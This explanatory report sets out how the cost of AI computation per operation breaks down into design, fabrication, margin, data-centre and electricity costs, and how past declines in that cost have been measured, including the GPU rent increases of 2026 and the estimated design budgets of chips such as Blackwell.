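# What AI computation costs: chip design, fabrication and running cost per operation, and whether the past decline can be extrapolated

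## What makes up the cost of a computation

The cost of AI computation is the price of the arithmetic that trains an AI model or runs it for users. Nearly all of this arithmetic runs on AI chips, which do many simple calculations in parallel. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Chips and computing time on them account for 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The amount of arithmetic a dollar buys has grown for decades, and many forecasts of AI assume that it will keep growing at the same rate. Whether it can depends on what the dollar pays for: the chip's design, its manufacture, the seller's profit, the machinery around the chip, and electricity.

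### From one operation to a working chip

The unit of AI computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication on numbers stored with a fractional part. Computers store these numbers in a form much like scientific notation (6.02 × 10²³), using some bits for the digits and others for the exponent. The EU's AI Act defines the term slightly more broadly, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" (European Commission, *Article 3*). Speed is measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so readers need to know the number format to interpret a figure in FLOP/s. The worked example below assumes 16 bits.

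To design a chip, engineers at a company such as Nvidia or AMD decide what it must do, describe its circuits in abstract form, and use specialised software to turn that description into a physical layout, which they simulate and check. The layout is specific to one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology with a label such as "5 nm". Design takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The company pays for the design once, however many chips it sells.

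Most designers own no factory and send the layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For nearly all leading AI chips, the foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. The layout first becomes a set of photomasks, patterned plates that work like stencils. The foundry shines ultraviolet light through them onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 mm across, and etches the pattern into the surface. Hundreds of such steps build up transistors and wiring over the whole wafer at once. Machines then cut the wafer into dies, small rectangles that each carry one circuit. Some dies have defects, and their cost is spread over the good ones. The share that works is called the yield. Finally, TSMC mounts the good dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make, and connects them in one package.

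Each company in this chain counts the previous company's price as a cost. In 2020 CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, used a model to estimate that TSMC would charge $16,988 for a 5 nm wafer. Of that, $4,235 was for wear on the factory and its equipment, and the rest was other costs and TSMC's markup. "Fabrication cost" here means what the designer pays, including the profits of the foundry and the memory makers.

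The finished module goes to a data centre owner, who installs it in a server, connects the servers to one another, houses and cools them, and pays for the electricity. One chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven running continuously. Some owners use the chips themselves. Others rent them out by the hour, often to AI developers, at a single rate that has to cover all the costs from chip design to electricity.

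### The accounting identity

These payments combine into the cost of one operation:

**Cost per FLOP = (D + F + R + S) / (P × u × T) + e × k × p**

The first term is the sum of the owner's one-time costs divided by the number of useful operations the chip will perform in its life. Spreading a purchase over its period of use is called amortisation. The second term is the cost of the electricity for a single operation.

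| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| D | Design cost per unit: the one-time expense of creating the chip, divided by the units sold | $2,000 |
| F | Fabrication cost of one finished module | $6,000 |
| R | Remaining profit: what the seller has left from the price after D and F | $22,000 |
| S | The chip's share of servers, network and building | $30,000 |
| P | Peak speed | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
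| u | Utilisation: the fraction of peak speed that goes into useful work, averaged over the chip's life | 40% |
| T | Service life | 5 years, or 1.58 × 10⁸ seconds |
| e | Energy per operation: electricity that the chip and its share of the server draw, per useful FLOP | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² joules |
| k | Overhead for cooling and power distribution | 1.2 |
| p | Electricity price | $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, or $2.2 × 10⁻⁸ per joule |

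The values are round numbers, but none is far from those of current hardware. The four dollar amounts add up to $60,000. At 40% of its peak, the chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, or 1.58 × 10²³ over five years. Dividing the cost by that number gives $3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ per FLOP. For the second term, suppose that the chip and its share of the server together draw 1,500 watts, which is 1.5 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation. Multiplying this by 1.2 for cooling and by the electricity price gives $4 × 10⁻²⁰ per FLOP. The total is $4.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ per FLOP.

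A billion billion operations (10¹⁸) cost 42 cents. Servers, network and building account for 19 of those cents, the seller's remaining profit for 14, fabrication and electricity for about 4 each, and design for about 1. Over five years, a chip's electricity therefore costs roughly as much as its fabrication.

A more detailed model from Epoch AI gives a similar result. Epoch estimated the yearly cost of owning and running a 1-gigawatt AI data centre at $8.5 million per megawatt, which is $12,750 for a 1,500-watt share, compared with about $13,300 in the example. Energy makes up roughly 7% of the total in Epoch's model, according to the technology analysis firm theCUBE Research. In the example it makes up just under 10%.

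Utilisation is one of several entries in the table that depend more on judgement than on measurement. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and the advertised peak often assumes conditions that real work does not meet. For Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, took 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the best possible case and about 10¹⁵ as an optimistic average in practice. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra assumed a utilisation of about one third in a 2020 report, according to the essay series *Transformative AI and Compute*. Chips also draw power while they wait, so the table defines e per *useful* operation, and poor utilisation therefore raises both terms of the identity.

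Service life is even harder to estimate, because chips usually become outdated before they break. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, although such chips remain in use for less demanding work. Assuming a service life of four years instead of five raises the first term of the example by a quarter.

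*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reduces a chip's value at the rate at which newer chips improve, instead of assuming a fixed lifetime. The chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year, compared with 80% if its cost were spread evenly over five years. This method correctly implies that a chip costs more to own today if computation gets cheaper faster, because the chip loses value sooner.

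The identity also omits expenses such as staff, maintenance and interest, of which interest is the largest. An owner who borrows the $60,000 at 10% and repays it over five years pays about $15,800 a year, rather than the $12,000 in the identity. Cottier and colleagues also left out financing. This omission makes any single estimate too low, but it has little effect on a trend over time if interest rates stay constant.

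### Cost, price and rent

People who ask what a chip costs may mean any of three sums. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, shows how far apart they lie.

The lowest measure of a chip's cost is what its maker pays to produce it. Nvidia pays around $6,400 to have one B200 module produced, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. That estimate covers dies, memory, packaging, losses from defects and some auxiliary parts. It leaves out research and development, software, and everything that surrounds the chip in a data centre.

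The buyer reportedly pays $30,000 to $40,000 for the chip. The margin, which is the share of the price above fabrication cost, is about 80% here. Not all of it is profit, because the designer also has to recover its design cost from it, so the identity lists D and R separately. Nvidia's margin is probably lower on whole servers and racks than on the bare chip. A company that designs chips for its own use may avoid most of the markup. For example, Epoch AI estimates the price of a Google TPU as the production cost plus the profit of Broadcom, Google's partner in making the chips.

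The third sum is the rent, an hourly price that includes electricity, the building and the owner's profit. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the implied rent of a B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour in the week to 28 November 2026, while the rent of the newer B300 fell. The illustrative chip above costs its owner about $1.50 an hour. Rented around the clock at $9.52, it would pay back its $60,000 in about nine months. Costs cannot explain a gap that large, but scarcity can, because AI companies want more chips than the supply chain delivers. Chipmaking did not change during that week, so production costs do not explain why one rent rose and the other fell.

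Even for a single chip model, the rental price depends on how it is measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour according to an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Both are well above the roughly $1 an hour that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated in 2023 as the least an owner could pay for the chip and its energy.

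The choice among these sums can change a conclusion by a large factor. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost $800 million to buy. The final training run used only a small part of the hardware's life, so its amortised cost, including energy, was $40 million. The amortised cost is the better guide to what the computation cost, though the purchase price is useful for estimating how much capital a newcomer would need to enter the field. Across many models, estimates based on cloud rents were on average about twice as high as estimates based on the owner's costs, but the two methods agreed closely on how fast spending had grown. Rents can therefore be used to estimate the trend in costs, though not their level, provided that the ratio of rent to cost holds steady. The B200's rent in late 2026 suggests that this ratio is not always steady.

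### Why a forecaster splits the total

AI forecasts estimate the dollar cost of a task by dividing the computation it needs by the computation a dollar buys. At the example's 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $42 million. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the same relation as two conversions. Hardware price-performance turns dollars into operations, and the efficiency of the algorithms turns operations into a model's performance. Small differences in the growth rate of price-performance compound over a long forecast. After twenty years, a dollar buys 190 times as much computation if operations per dollar rise by 30% a year, but 38 times as much if they rise by 20%.

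Extrapolating from the past total alone is a problem because the terms in the identity have different causes. Design cost per unit depends on how many chips the designer sells and how often it starts a new design, fabrication cost depends on yields and memory prices, and profit depends on competition. Some of these terms can even move in opposite directions for the same reason. *Transformative AI and Compute* distinguishes chips that get faster for the same money from chips that get cheaper at the same speed, and suggests that the second kind of progress follows when the first slows down. Once designs stop changing quickly, a company can spread the cost of each one over more units.

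They also have different limits. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that chip costs could still fall sharply by known routes, such as larger production volumes and factory tools that stay in service longer, whereas physics limits how far energy per operation can fall. In an ordinary transistor at room temperature, it takes at least 60 millivolts to change the current tenfold, whatever the material or shape. If they are right, the second term of the identity will eventually fall more slowly than the first. If D, F, R and S all shrink to a tenth in the worked example while electricity stays the same, the total falls by a factor of a little over five, and electricity's share rises from 10% to 51%. Extrapolating from the earlier totals would not predict this, because electricity's slower decline barely affected the total while its share was small.

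Epoch AI finds that operations per watt and operations per dollar have so far improved at about the same rate, so each dollar spent on AI chips has bought hardware that draws roughly the same number of watts. Over that period, extrapolating the total cost of an operation would have been nearly as accurate as extrapolating its parts separately. Within the chip module, however, the shares have changed. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of the major designers' spending on components between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, while the dies that do the arithmetic stayed at 13% to 14%.

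## Choosing a unit and measuring the past decline

Price-performance is speed divided by price, and there are several reasonable ways to measure each. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for example, divides peak speed in a 32-bit format by the purchase price of the chip alone, in 2024 dollars. A forecaster who uses different measures can find growth several times faster or slower for the same hardware.

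### Six choices that change the answer

Utilisation, the share of peak speed that goes into useful work, changes over time, so the choice between peak and achieved speed affects the growth of price-performance as well as its level. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that the combined capacity of AI chips to run agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' combined peak speed grew 2.6-fold. Both figures cover the same chips at the same prices, so price-performance improved about 1.8 times as much on agents' work as at peak speed.

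The measured decline also depends on the kind of work. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, compared the prices of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers, with their scores on standard test programs. Between 2000 and 2005, the performance a dollar bought grew 80% a year when measured by how many integer tasks a machine finished in a given time, but only 29% a year when measured by the speed of a single task. Chips with several processing cores can do many tasks at once without doing any one of them much faster.

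Number format often has an even larger effect. Since 2017 Nvidia's AI chips have included tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, mostly in shorter formats. Compared with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI finds average speeds 6 times higher with a 19-bit format, 11 times higher with 16 bits and 13 times higher with 8-bit integers. These formats and circuits account for about half of the improvement in speed since their introduction. Format also affects the growth rate of price-performance. Bergal's 2019 estimate, one of several older ones that Epoch AI collected in 2022, was 17% a year at 32 bits, 26% at 16 bits, and 47% at 16 bits with instructions that combine a multiplication and an addition. Bergal had only nine data points, so the exact rates are not very reliable.

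Gains from shorter numbers also run out, because a designer who has gone from 32 bits to 4 can halve the length only twice more. NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) divides a 1,000-fold speed gain over ten years into factors of about 16 from number formats, 12.5 from more complex instructions, 2.5 from new process nodes and 2 from skipping zeros.

Tracking progress in either the newest number format or an old one can be misleading. According to Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), developers were slow to train models in each new format, so a series that always uses the newest one dates the gain too early. A series that uses an old format can mislead because manufacturers may lose interest in that format. Nvidia's B200 performs 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit integers, but its successor, Blackwell Ultra, performs only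 1.6 × 10¹⁴. A series in that format would show a 96% drop in speed, although the newer chip is faster at nearly everything AI developers do.

The third choice is whether to price the chip alone or the whole system. Servers, including their chips, make up 60% of the cost of owning a 1-gigawatt data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* (2026). Including the rest of the system changes the trend only if its price changes at a different rate from the chip's. Suppose a new chip is four times as fast as the old one and costs twice as much, so its own price-performance doubles. If the rest of the system originally cost as much as the old chip and its price stays the same, the system's price-performance rises 2.7-fold. If the price of the rest triples, the system's price-performance rises only 1.6-fold. To capture this effect, Epoch AI has in some of its work priced each GPU at one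 eighth of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server.

Purchase and rental prices can diverge even more. The economist William Nordhaus, whose 2001 study is the starting point for most of this literature, calculated what an hour of use costs an owner, assuming 10% interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year. A $1,000 computer then costs $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour. Because he held these assumptions constant, his hourly cost falls at the same rate as the purchase price. Market rents can move differently from purchase prices, as they did in 2026.

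Adjusting for inflation matters less. For AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI finds growth of 49% a year after adjusting for consumer prices and 45% without adjustment. Coyle and Hampton instead used an index for the whole economy, and Epoch's server-based series used a producer price index for the data industry. Falling computer prices can pull down an index specific to computing, and dividing by that index would then remove part of the decline that the forecaster wants to measure.

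The last choice is which chips to count. Epoch AI found that price-performance grew 26% a year from 2006 to 2021 when it counted only the GPU with the best price-performance in each month, compared with 33% for all GPUs. An average over different kinds of chip depends on their weights, which are often guesses. Coyle and Hampton combined CPUs and GPUs into one index for 2015 to 2022, and found growth of 4% a year if GPUs' share of use had reached 5% by the end, but 21% if it had reached 50%. The 21% is slightly higher than their figure for GPUs alone because switching to a cheaper kind of computing also saves money.

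### Eighty years of estimates

Nordhaus compared machines from a century and a half by converting their speeds into standard operations, a fixed mixture of additions and multiplications. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, summarises the results as average price-performance growth of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. It gives growth rates below 30% a year for the 1960s and 1970s and around 80% for the 1980s and 1990s.

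Other long series agree with Nordhaus's, though partly because they share his data. Much of his data came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, as did most of the data that Muehlhauser and Rieber extended to 2014. They found a tenfold gain roughly every five years. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom used a separate collection of CPU prices. Price-performance in their data grew tenfold every 5.6 years when measured in instructions per second, but every 7.7 years when measured in floating-point operations, the relevant measure for AI.

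Around 2017 the decline seemed to be slowing. Grace (2017), writing for AI Impacts, found that a tenfold gain in operations per dollar, which had been taking about four years, was now taking about twelve, so the annual gain had fallen from 78% to 21%. She relied on the theoretical speeds of GPUs and on a large collection of benchmark scores, and called looking up prices and speeds "a real mess". Errors in such data that hardly affect a sixty-year trend can hide a change over six years.

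Epoch AI's 2022 study had more data for the same period. It merged two existing datasets to cover 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and fitted an exponential trend to their peak 32-bit speed per dollar. Epoch AI found that this price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72). For the 26 GPUs in the dataset that researchers had used for machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but the interval ran from 1.54 to 3.13, so the difference could be chance. Epoch AI also suspected that the shorter doubling time reflected AI laboratories moving to better chips over time, and it preferred a figure of about 2.5 years.

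Coyle and Hampton used the same 470 GPUs but allowed the growth rate to change in 2015. They found growth of 39% a year before that date and 21% after it. For CPUs, they also allowed a change in 2005, and annual growth fell from 57% to 23% and then to 3%. The 2005 change has a physical reason. Until about 2004, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, and when this relation (known as Dennard scaling) broke down, designers could no longer keep raising clock speeds. They chose 2015 mainly to space the periods evenly, so the data do not identify that year as a turning point.

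Coyle and Hampton print their rates with a percent sign, but the numbers are changes in the base-10 logarithm multiplied by 100. Their "8.1%" for GPUs after 2015 therefore means a factor of 10^0.081, or 1.21 a year. This section uses the converted figures.

| Source | Hardware and measure | Period | Growth in price-performance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Computers, standard operations | 1940–2001 | 55% |
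| Sandberg and Bostrom | CPUs, floating-point operations | to 2008 | 35% |
| Grace | GPU peak speeds and benchmark scores | years before 2017 | about 21% |
| Epoch AI | 470 GPUs, 32-bit peak | 2006–2021 | 33% |
| Epoch AI | 26 GPUs used in machine learning, 32-bit peak | 2006–2021 | 40% |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, average of four test scores | 2000–2005 | 57% |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, average of four test scores | 2005–2015 | 23% |
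| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, average of four test scores | 2015–2022 | 3% |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs, 32-bit peak | 2006–2015 | 39% |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs, 32-bit peak | 2015–2022 | 21% |
| Epoch AI | AI chips sold, bit-weighted peak | 2023–2025 | 49% |

A slow decade is weak evidence that the decline in cost per operation is ending. Growth in operations per dollar also slowed in the 1960s and 1970s, and then the growth rate more than doubled. The recent slowdown also looks much worse in CPUs than in GPUs, and AI developers had moved to GPUs by then.

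### The rate from 2023 to 2025

The most useful current estimate follows the money. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the speed of all the AI chips sold and divides it by the total spent on them:

**Performance per dollar = Σ (speed × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)**

Both sums run over 24 chip models. The result is an average weighted by spending, so a bargain that few people buy has little effect. In the last quarter of 2025, about four fifths of the spending went to the GB200 and GB300, two chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The GB200 offered 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar and the GB300 offered 2.33 times. The weighted average across all chips was about 2.3 times.

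Epoch adjusts for number format by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 2 × 10¹⁵ on 8-bit numbers scores 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations a second either way. Shortening the numbers therefore raises the score only if speed more than doubles with each halving of the bit length.

On this measure, a dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), a doubling time of 1.7 years. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers were mostly choosing H100s, then roughly doubled each year after Blackwell chips became the main choice.

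The three years of data contain only one such jump, so the rate depends on how one fits the trend. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year rather than 49%. In the final quarter, when Blackwell was already dominant, the average rose by only 2% to 3%. Extrapolating the 49% rate assumes that another generation will bring as large a gain as Blackwell did, on a similar schedule.

In Epoch's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 delivers 4.4 times as much. Most buyers could not have bought these chips at the prices Epoch uses, because they include only what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its margin. The two chips made up about 5% of spending in late 2025 and supplied 11% of the performance. If more spending shifts to in-house chips, average performance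 per dollar will rise even if no chip becomes cheaper to make.

Other simplifications could raise or lower the result. Except for the H100 and H200, each chip has one price throughout the series, so later discounts do not appear. The series uses peak speeds from data sheets and counts chips when they are sold, which may be well before anyone switches them on.

### One comparison in three formats

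Nvidia's P100 came out in April 2016 and the GB300's processor, Blackwell Ultra, in August 2025. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 costs about 5.5 times the P100's launch price, after inflation, and is roughly 200 times as fast, so it delivers about 37 times as much computation per dollar. Epoch AI also lists speeds by number format, so one can repeat the comparison within a single format.

| Measure of speed | P100 | GB300 | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar | Gain per dollar, per year |
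|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-weighted peak | about 3 × 10¹⁴ | about 6 × 10¹⁶ | 200 | 37 | 47% |
| 16-bit operations | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 130 | 24 | 40% |
| Ordinary 32-bit operations | 9.3 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹³ | 8.6 | 1.6 | 5% |

The gain is about a third smaller at 16 bits. At 32 bits, almost all of it disappears, and arithmetic per dollar rose 60% in nine years.

The 32-bit row understates progress for AI, because Nvidia devoted most of the added circuitry to tensor cores, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic does not run on. Developers who want something close to 32-bit precision can use the 19-bit format, in which the GB300 reaches 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 130 times the P100's 32-bit speed. Most of the difference between the rows thus comes from specialised circuits rather than from short numbers alone. Neither the specialised circuits nor the shorter formats speed up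 programs that need true 32-bit arithmetic.

The number format also affects the estimate for 2023 to 2025. The H100 has practically the same bit-weighted speed at 8 bits as at 16. The GB300's 16-bit speed equals 4 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations a second, a third less than the 6 × 10¹⁶ implied by Epoch's comparison, which presumably uses the chip's 4-bit peak. If Epoch's formula uses the GB300's 16-bit speed instead, with nothing else changed, the fitted growth rate falls from 49% to about 40% a year. The 49% rate is right for work that runs well on 4-bit numbers.

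### Why rents rose in 2026

H100 rents rose from late 2025, although most people in the industry had expected them to fall as Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), from a semiconductor research firm that surveys more than 100 market participants each month, put the price of a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. Demand from AI agents and from image and video generation had exceeded supply. Memory had also become so expensive that server makers raised their prices, and some data centre operators postponed or dropped new installations.

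The rise continued into the autumn. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24, reported that the H100's hourly rent on the trading platform Ornn had climbed from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September. The consultancy IntuitionLabs found that Amazon's cloud service AWS had raised its rate for reserved blocks of H100 time from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October. By 28 November the newer B300 rented for $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes.

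These figures come from different markets and do not form one series. In October 2026 AWS's on-demand rate of $6.88 an hour was two and a half times the H100 price in the transaction index mentioned earlier. SemiAnalysis warns that advertised prices often stay flat for months and then jump, while most renting happens under private contracts of six months or longer.

Hourly rents can rise without computation becoming more expensive, because newer chips do more computation per hour. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that the median advertised hourly rent for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although the chips on offer changed in that time. The median for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

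Dividing rent by speed removes this effect. The cloud provider Nebius raised its prices on 1 October 2026. *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, a notice on the Chinese technology news site TMTPost, lists the old and new rates. The last two columns show each rate divided by the chip's peak 16-bit speed.

| Chip | Old rent per hour | New rent per hour | Old rent per 10¹⁸ FLOP | New rent per 10¹⁸ FLOP |
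|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | $1.08 | $1.26 |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | $0.90 | $1.07 |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | $0.87 | $1.06 |

Customers who stayed with the H100 paid 17% more per operation, and those already on a B300 paid 21% more. A customer who moved from an H100 at the old price to a B300 at the new price paid 2% less per operation, despite paying two and a half times as much per hour.

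Renting computation on a given chip therefore became more expensive, and a price-performance series based on rents would have shown performance per dollar falling. The chip's cost to its owner need not have changed, so the increase widened the gap that scarcity had already opened between rent and cost. Competition can narrow such a gap quickly. Coyle and Hampton found that UK cloud prices fell most steeply around late 2013, when new providers entered the market.

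### Is the long-run trend faster than exponential?

In exponential growth the doubling time is constant, but some people believe that the doubling time of price-performance has been shrinking for more than a century. The forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) makes this case with a chart that the futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised, which begins with the calculating machines of 1900. The post adds one recent graphics card, AMD's RX 7600, and fits a curve by eye. On that curve the doubling time was 0.93 years in 2023 and still shrinking. The post projects that price-performance will improve roughly 1,000-fold by 2030, compared with about tenfold on an ordinary exponential trend.

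The reasoning is that each kind of hardware improves slowly at first, speeds up, then levels off before another replaces it. Someone who fits a trend to GPUs alone sees only one of these cycles and misses the larger pattern. This criticism is fair for short series, including Epoch's three years of chip sales. Growth did accelerate at least once, since AI Impacts found little or no clear improvement before the 1940s.

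After that the pattern does not hold. Growth was slower in the 1960s and 1970s than the average since 1940, faster in the next two decades, and slower again in most series after 2005. A curve through the whole century bends upwards largely because of the flat stretch at its beginning, which is little help in forecasting the 2020s. One commenter on the post, a former chip designer, looked at a Wikipedia list of the cheapest hardware in each period. A 100-fold gain took six years from 1997, nine from 2003 and eleven from 2012. The last interval ends with the same RX 7600 that the post relies on. AI Impacts had found an earlier version of that list poorly sourced, but its doubling times lengthen from 0.9 to 1.7 years, and under the theory they should shorten.

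The post also mixes units. Its table of recent chips lists 8-bit speeds alongside 16-bit ones. The table's 16-bit speed for the H100 is twice the one Epoch AI lists, because it includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Switching to shorter numbers partway through a series makes the end of the curve steeper, and only a few such switches are possible.

The forecast is also doubtful. Even a steady doubling time of 0.93 years gives a factor of only about 185 in seven years. Reaching 1,000 would require an average doubling time of 0.7 years.

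Some evidence from after the post suggests slower growth. At the post's doubling time of 0.93 years or less, price-performance should have grown at least 7.8-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. Epoch's average rose 2.5-fold. The post tracks the best price-performance on the market, while Epoch tracks what AI companies bought, but this difference seems unlikely to explain a threefold gap. The author had also suggested in the comments that growing demand for AI could bring chip prices down fast, whereas in 2026 growing demand drove rents up. A new kind of hardware could still restore the old pace, but we can't tell from the curve what it would be or when it would arrive.

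## Estimating design cost and the seller's margin

In the worked example, 10¹⁸ operations cost 42 cents, of which about 1 cent pays for design and 14 cents are the seller's remaining profit. To separate the two, a forecaster has to estimate the design cost. Better circuit design also contributes to progress by getting more operations out of the same silicon.

### What a new chip requires once

Most of the one-time cost is engineers' time. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* also lists design tools and the computers that run them, licences for ready-made circuit blocks, masks, test equipment, and the software customers need to use the chip. The largest single cost is verification and validation, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*. Engineers verify a design in simulation before manufacture and validate it on manufactured chips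 afterwards.

Design errors found after a chip is first made are expensive to fix because each correction requires new masks, trial wafers and a few months. Intel's Ice Lake server chip went through six revisions and launched 28 months after its first working sample, whereas Nvidia often takes less than a year to get from sample to launch.

The best-known cost estimates come from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). In 2018 it put the cost of designing a 5 nm chip at $542 million. Its later estimate for a 2 nm chip is $725 million, including $314 million for software and $154 million for verification (Shilov, *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*). *Cost Allocation in Semiconductor Chip Production* (2022), published by the component vendor VBsemi, gives a fuller series. VBsemi credits the series to executives of the chip company Marvell, but the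 series' 2 nm figure is so close to IBS's that IBS is probably the original source.

| Process node | IBS, 2014 | IBS, 2018 | VBsemi's series | Mask set (SemiAnalysis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | about $85M | $51M | $43M | over $1M |
| 16/14 nm | about $310M | $106M | – | – |
| 7 nm | – | – | $249M | over $10M |
| 5 nm | – | $542M | $449M | – |
| 3 nm | – | – | $581M | around $40M |
| 2 nm | – | – | $724M | – |

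In VBsemi's series, design cost rises 17-fold from 28 nm to 2 nm. But estimates for a given node fall as it ages. IBS cut its figure for 16/14 nm by two thirds between 2014 and 2018. Either the early estimates were too high or design gets much cheaper once tools and engineers have adapted to a node. Semiconductor Engineering calculates that the 5 nm estimate will end up near $280 million if it falls in the same way.

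Actual projects often cost much less. SemiAnalysis worked with several start-ups that created 7 nm chips for $50 million to $75 million each, including software. That is between a fifth and a third of the figure in the table, mainly because IBS assumes a company that owns no earlier designs and develops everything from scratch, while real companies reuse or license most of a chip. One of Arm's customers saved 80 engineer-years on a server chip by starting from Arm's ready-made blocks.

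The estimates by node are too low for the largest designers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2024 that the research and development budget for the Blackwell generation was "probably something like $10 billion", according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA spent $10 billion on developing its next-generation Blackwell GPU*. That is around 20 times the IBS figure for 5 nm, the process family Blackwell uses, though it covers a whole generation of products rather than one chip. Because the estimates can be far off in both directions, a forecaster should use the designer's own budget where one is available and keep the estimates for rough comparisons.

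### Dividing the budget by the units

Design cost per unit is the budget B divided by the number of units sold, N. Dividing again by the useful operations that each unit performs gives the design cost per operation:

**Design cost per FLOP = B / (N × P × u × T)**

Design cost per operation is the design budget divided by all the useful operations that every copy of the chip will ever perform. A larger budget therefore raises this cost only if it grows faster than the number of operations. If the budget, unit sales and speed all double from one generation to the next, design cost per operation halves.

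Blackwell units are hard to count. In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs in four quarters, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025). He was counting dies, and each module contains two, so Epoch AI takes the figure as 3 million modules. Mistaking the dies for modules would halve the estimated design cost per module. Huang also expected shipments of the new generation to reach 20 million, or 10 million modules if he counted the same way, though that number may include Blackwell's successor, Rubin. Epoch AI's B200 cost model assumes total Blackwell shipments of 4.5 to 5 million modules, which gives the design cost of $2,000 per module in the worked example.

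The estimate is very different for a custom chip made in small numbers. Suppose that a start-up spends $60 million on a 7 nm chip, a figure within SemiAnalysis's range. Suppose also that the chip is as fast as the D1, a 7 nm chip that Tesla designed for its own AI training, which performs 3.6 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second. Service life and utilisation are the same as in the worked example.

| Chip | Budget | Units sold | Design cost per unit | Design cost per 10¹⁸ FLOP |
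|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | $10 billion | 3 million | $3,300 | 2.1 cents |
| Blackwell | $10 billion | 5 million | $2,000 | 1.3 cents |
| Blackwell | $10 billion | 10 million | $1,000 | 0.6 cents |
| Custom 7 nm chip | $60 million | 1,000 | $60,000 | $2.62 |
| Custom 7 nm chip | $60 million | 10,000 | $6,000 | 26 cents |
| Custom 7 nm chip | $60 million | 100,000 | $600 | 2.6 cents |

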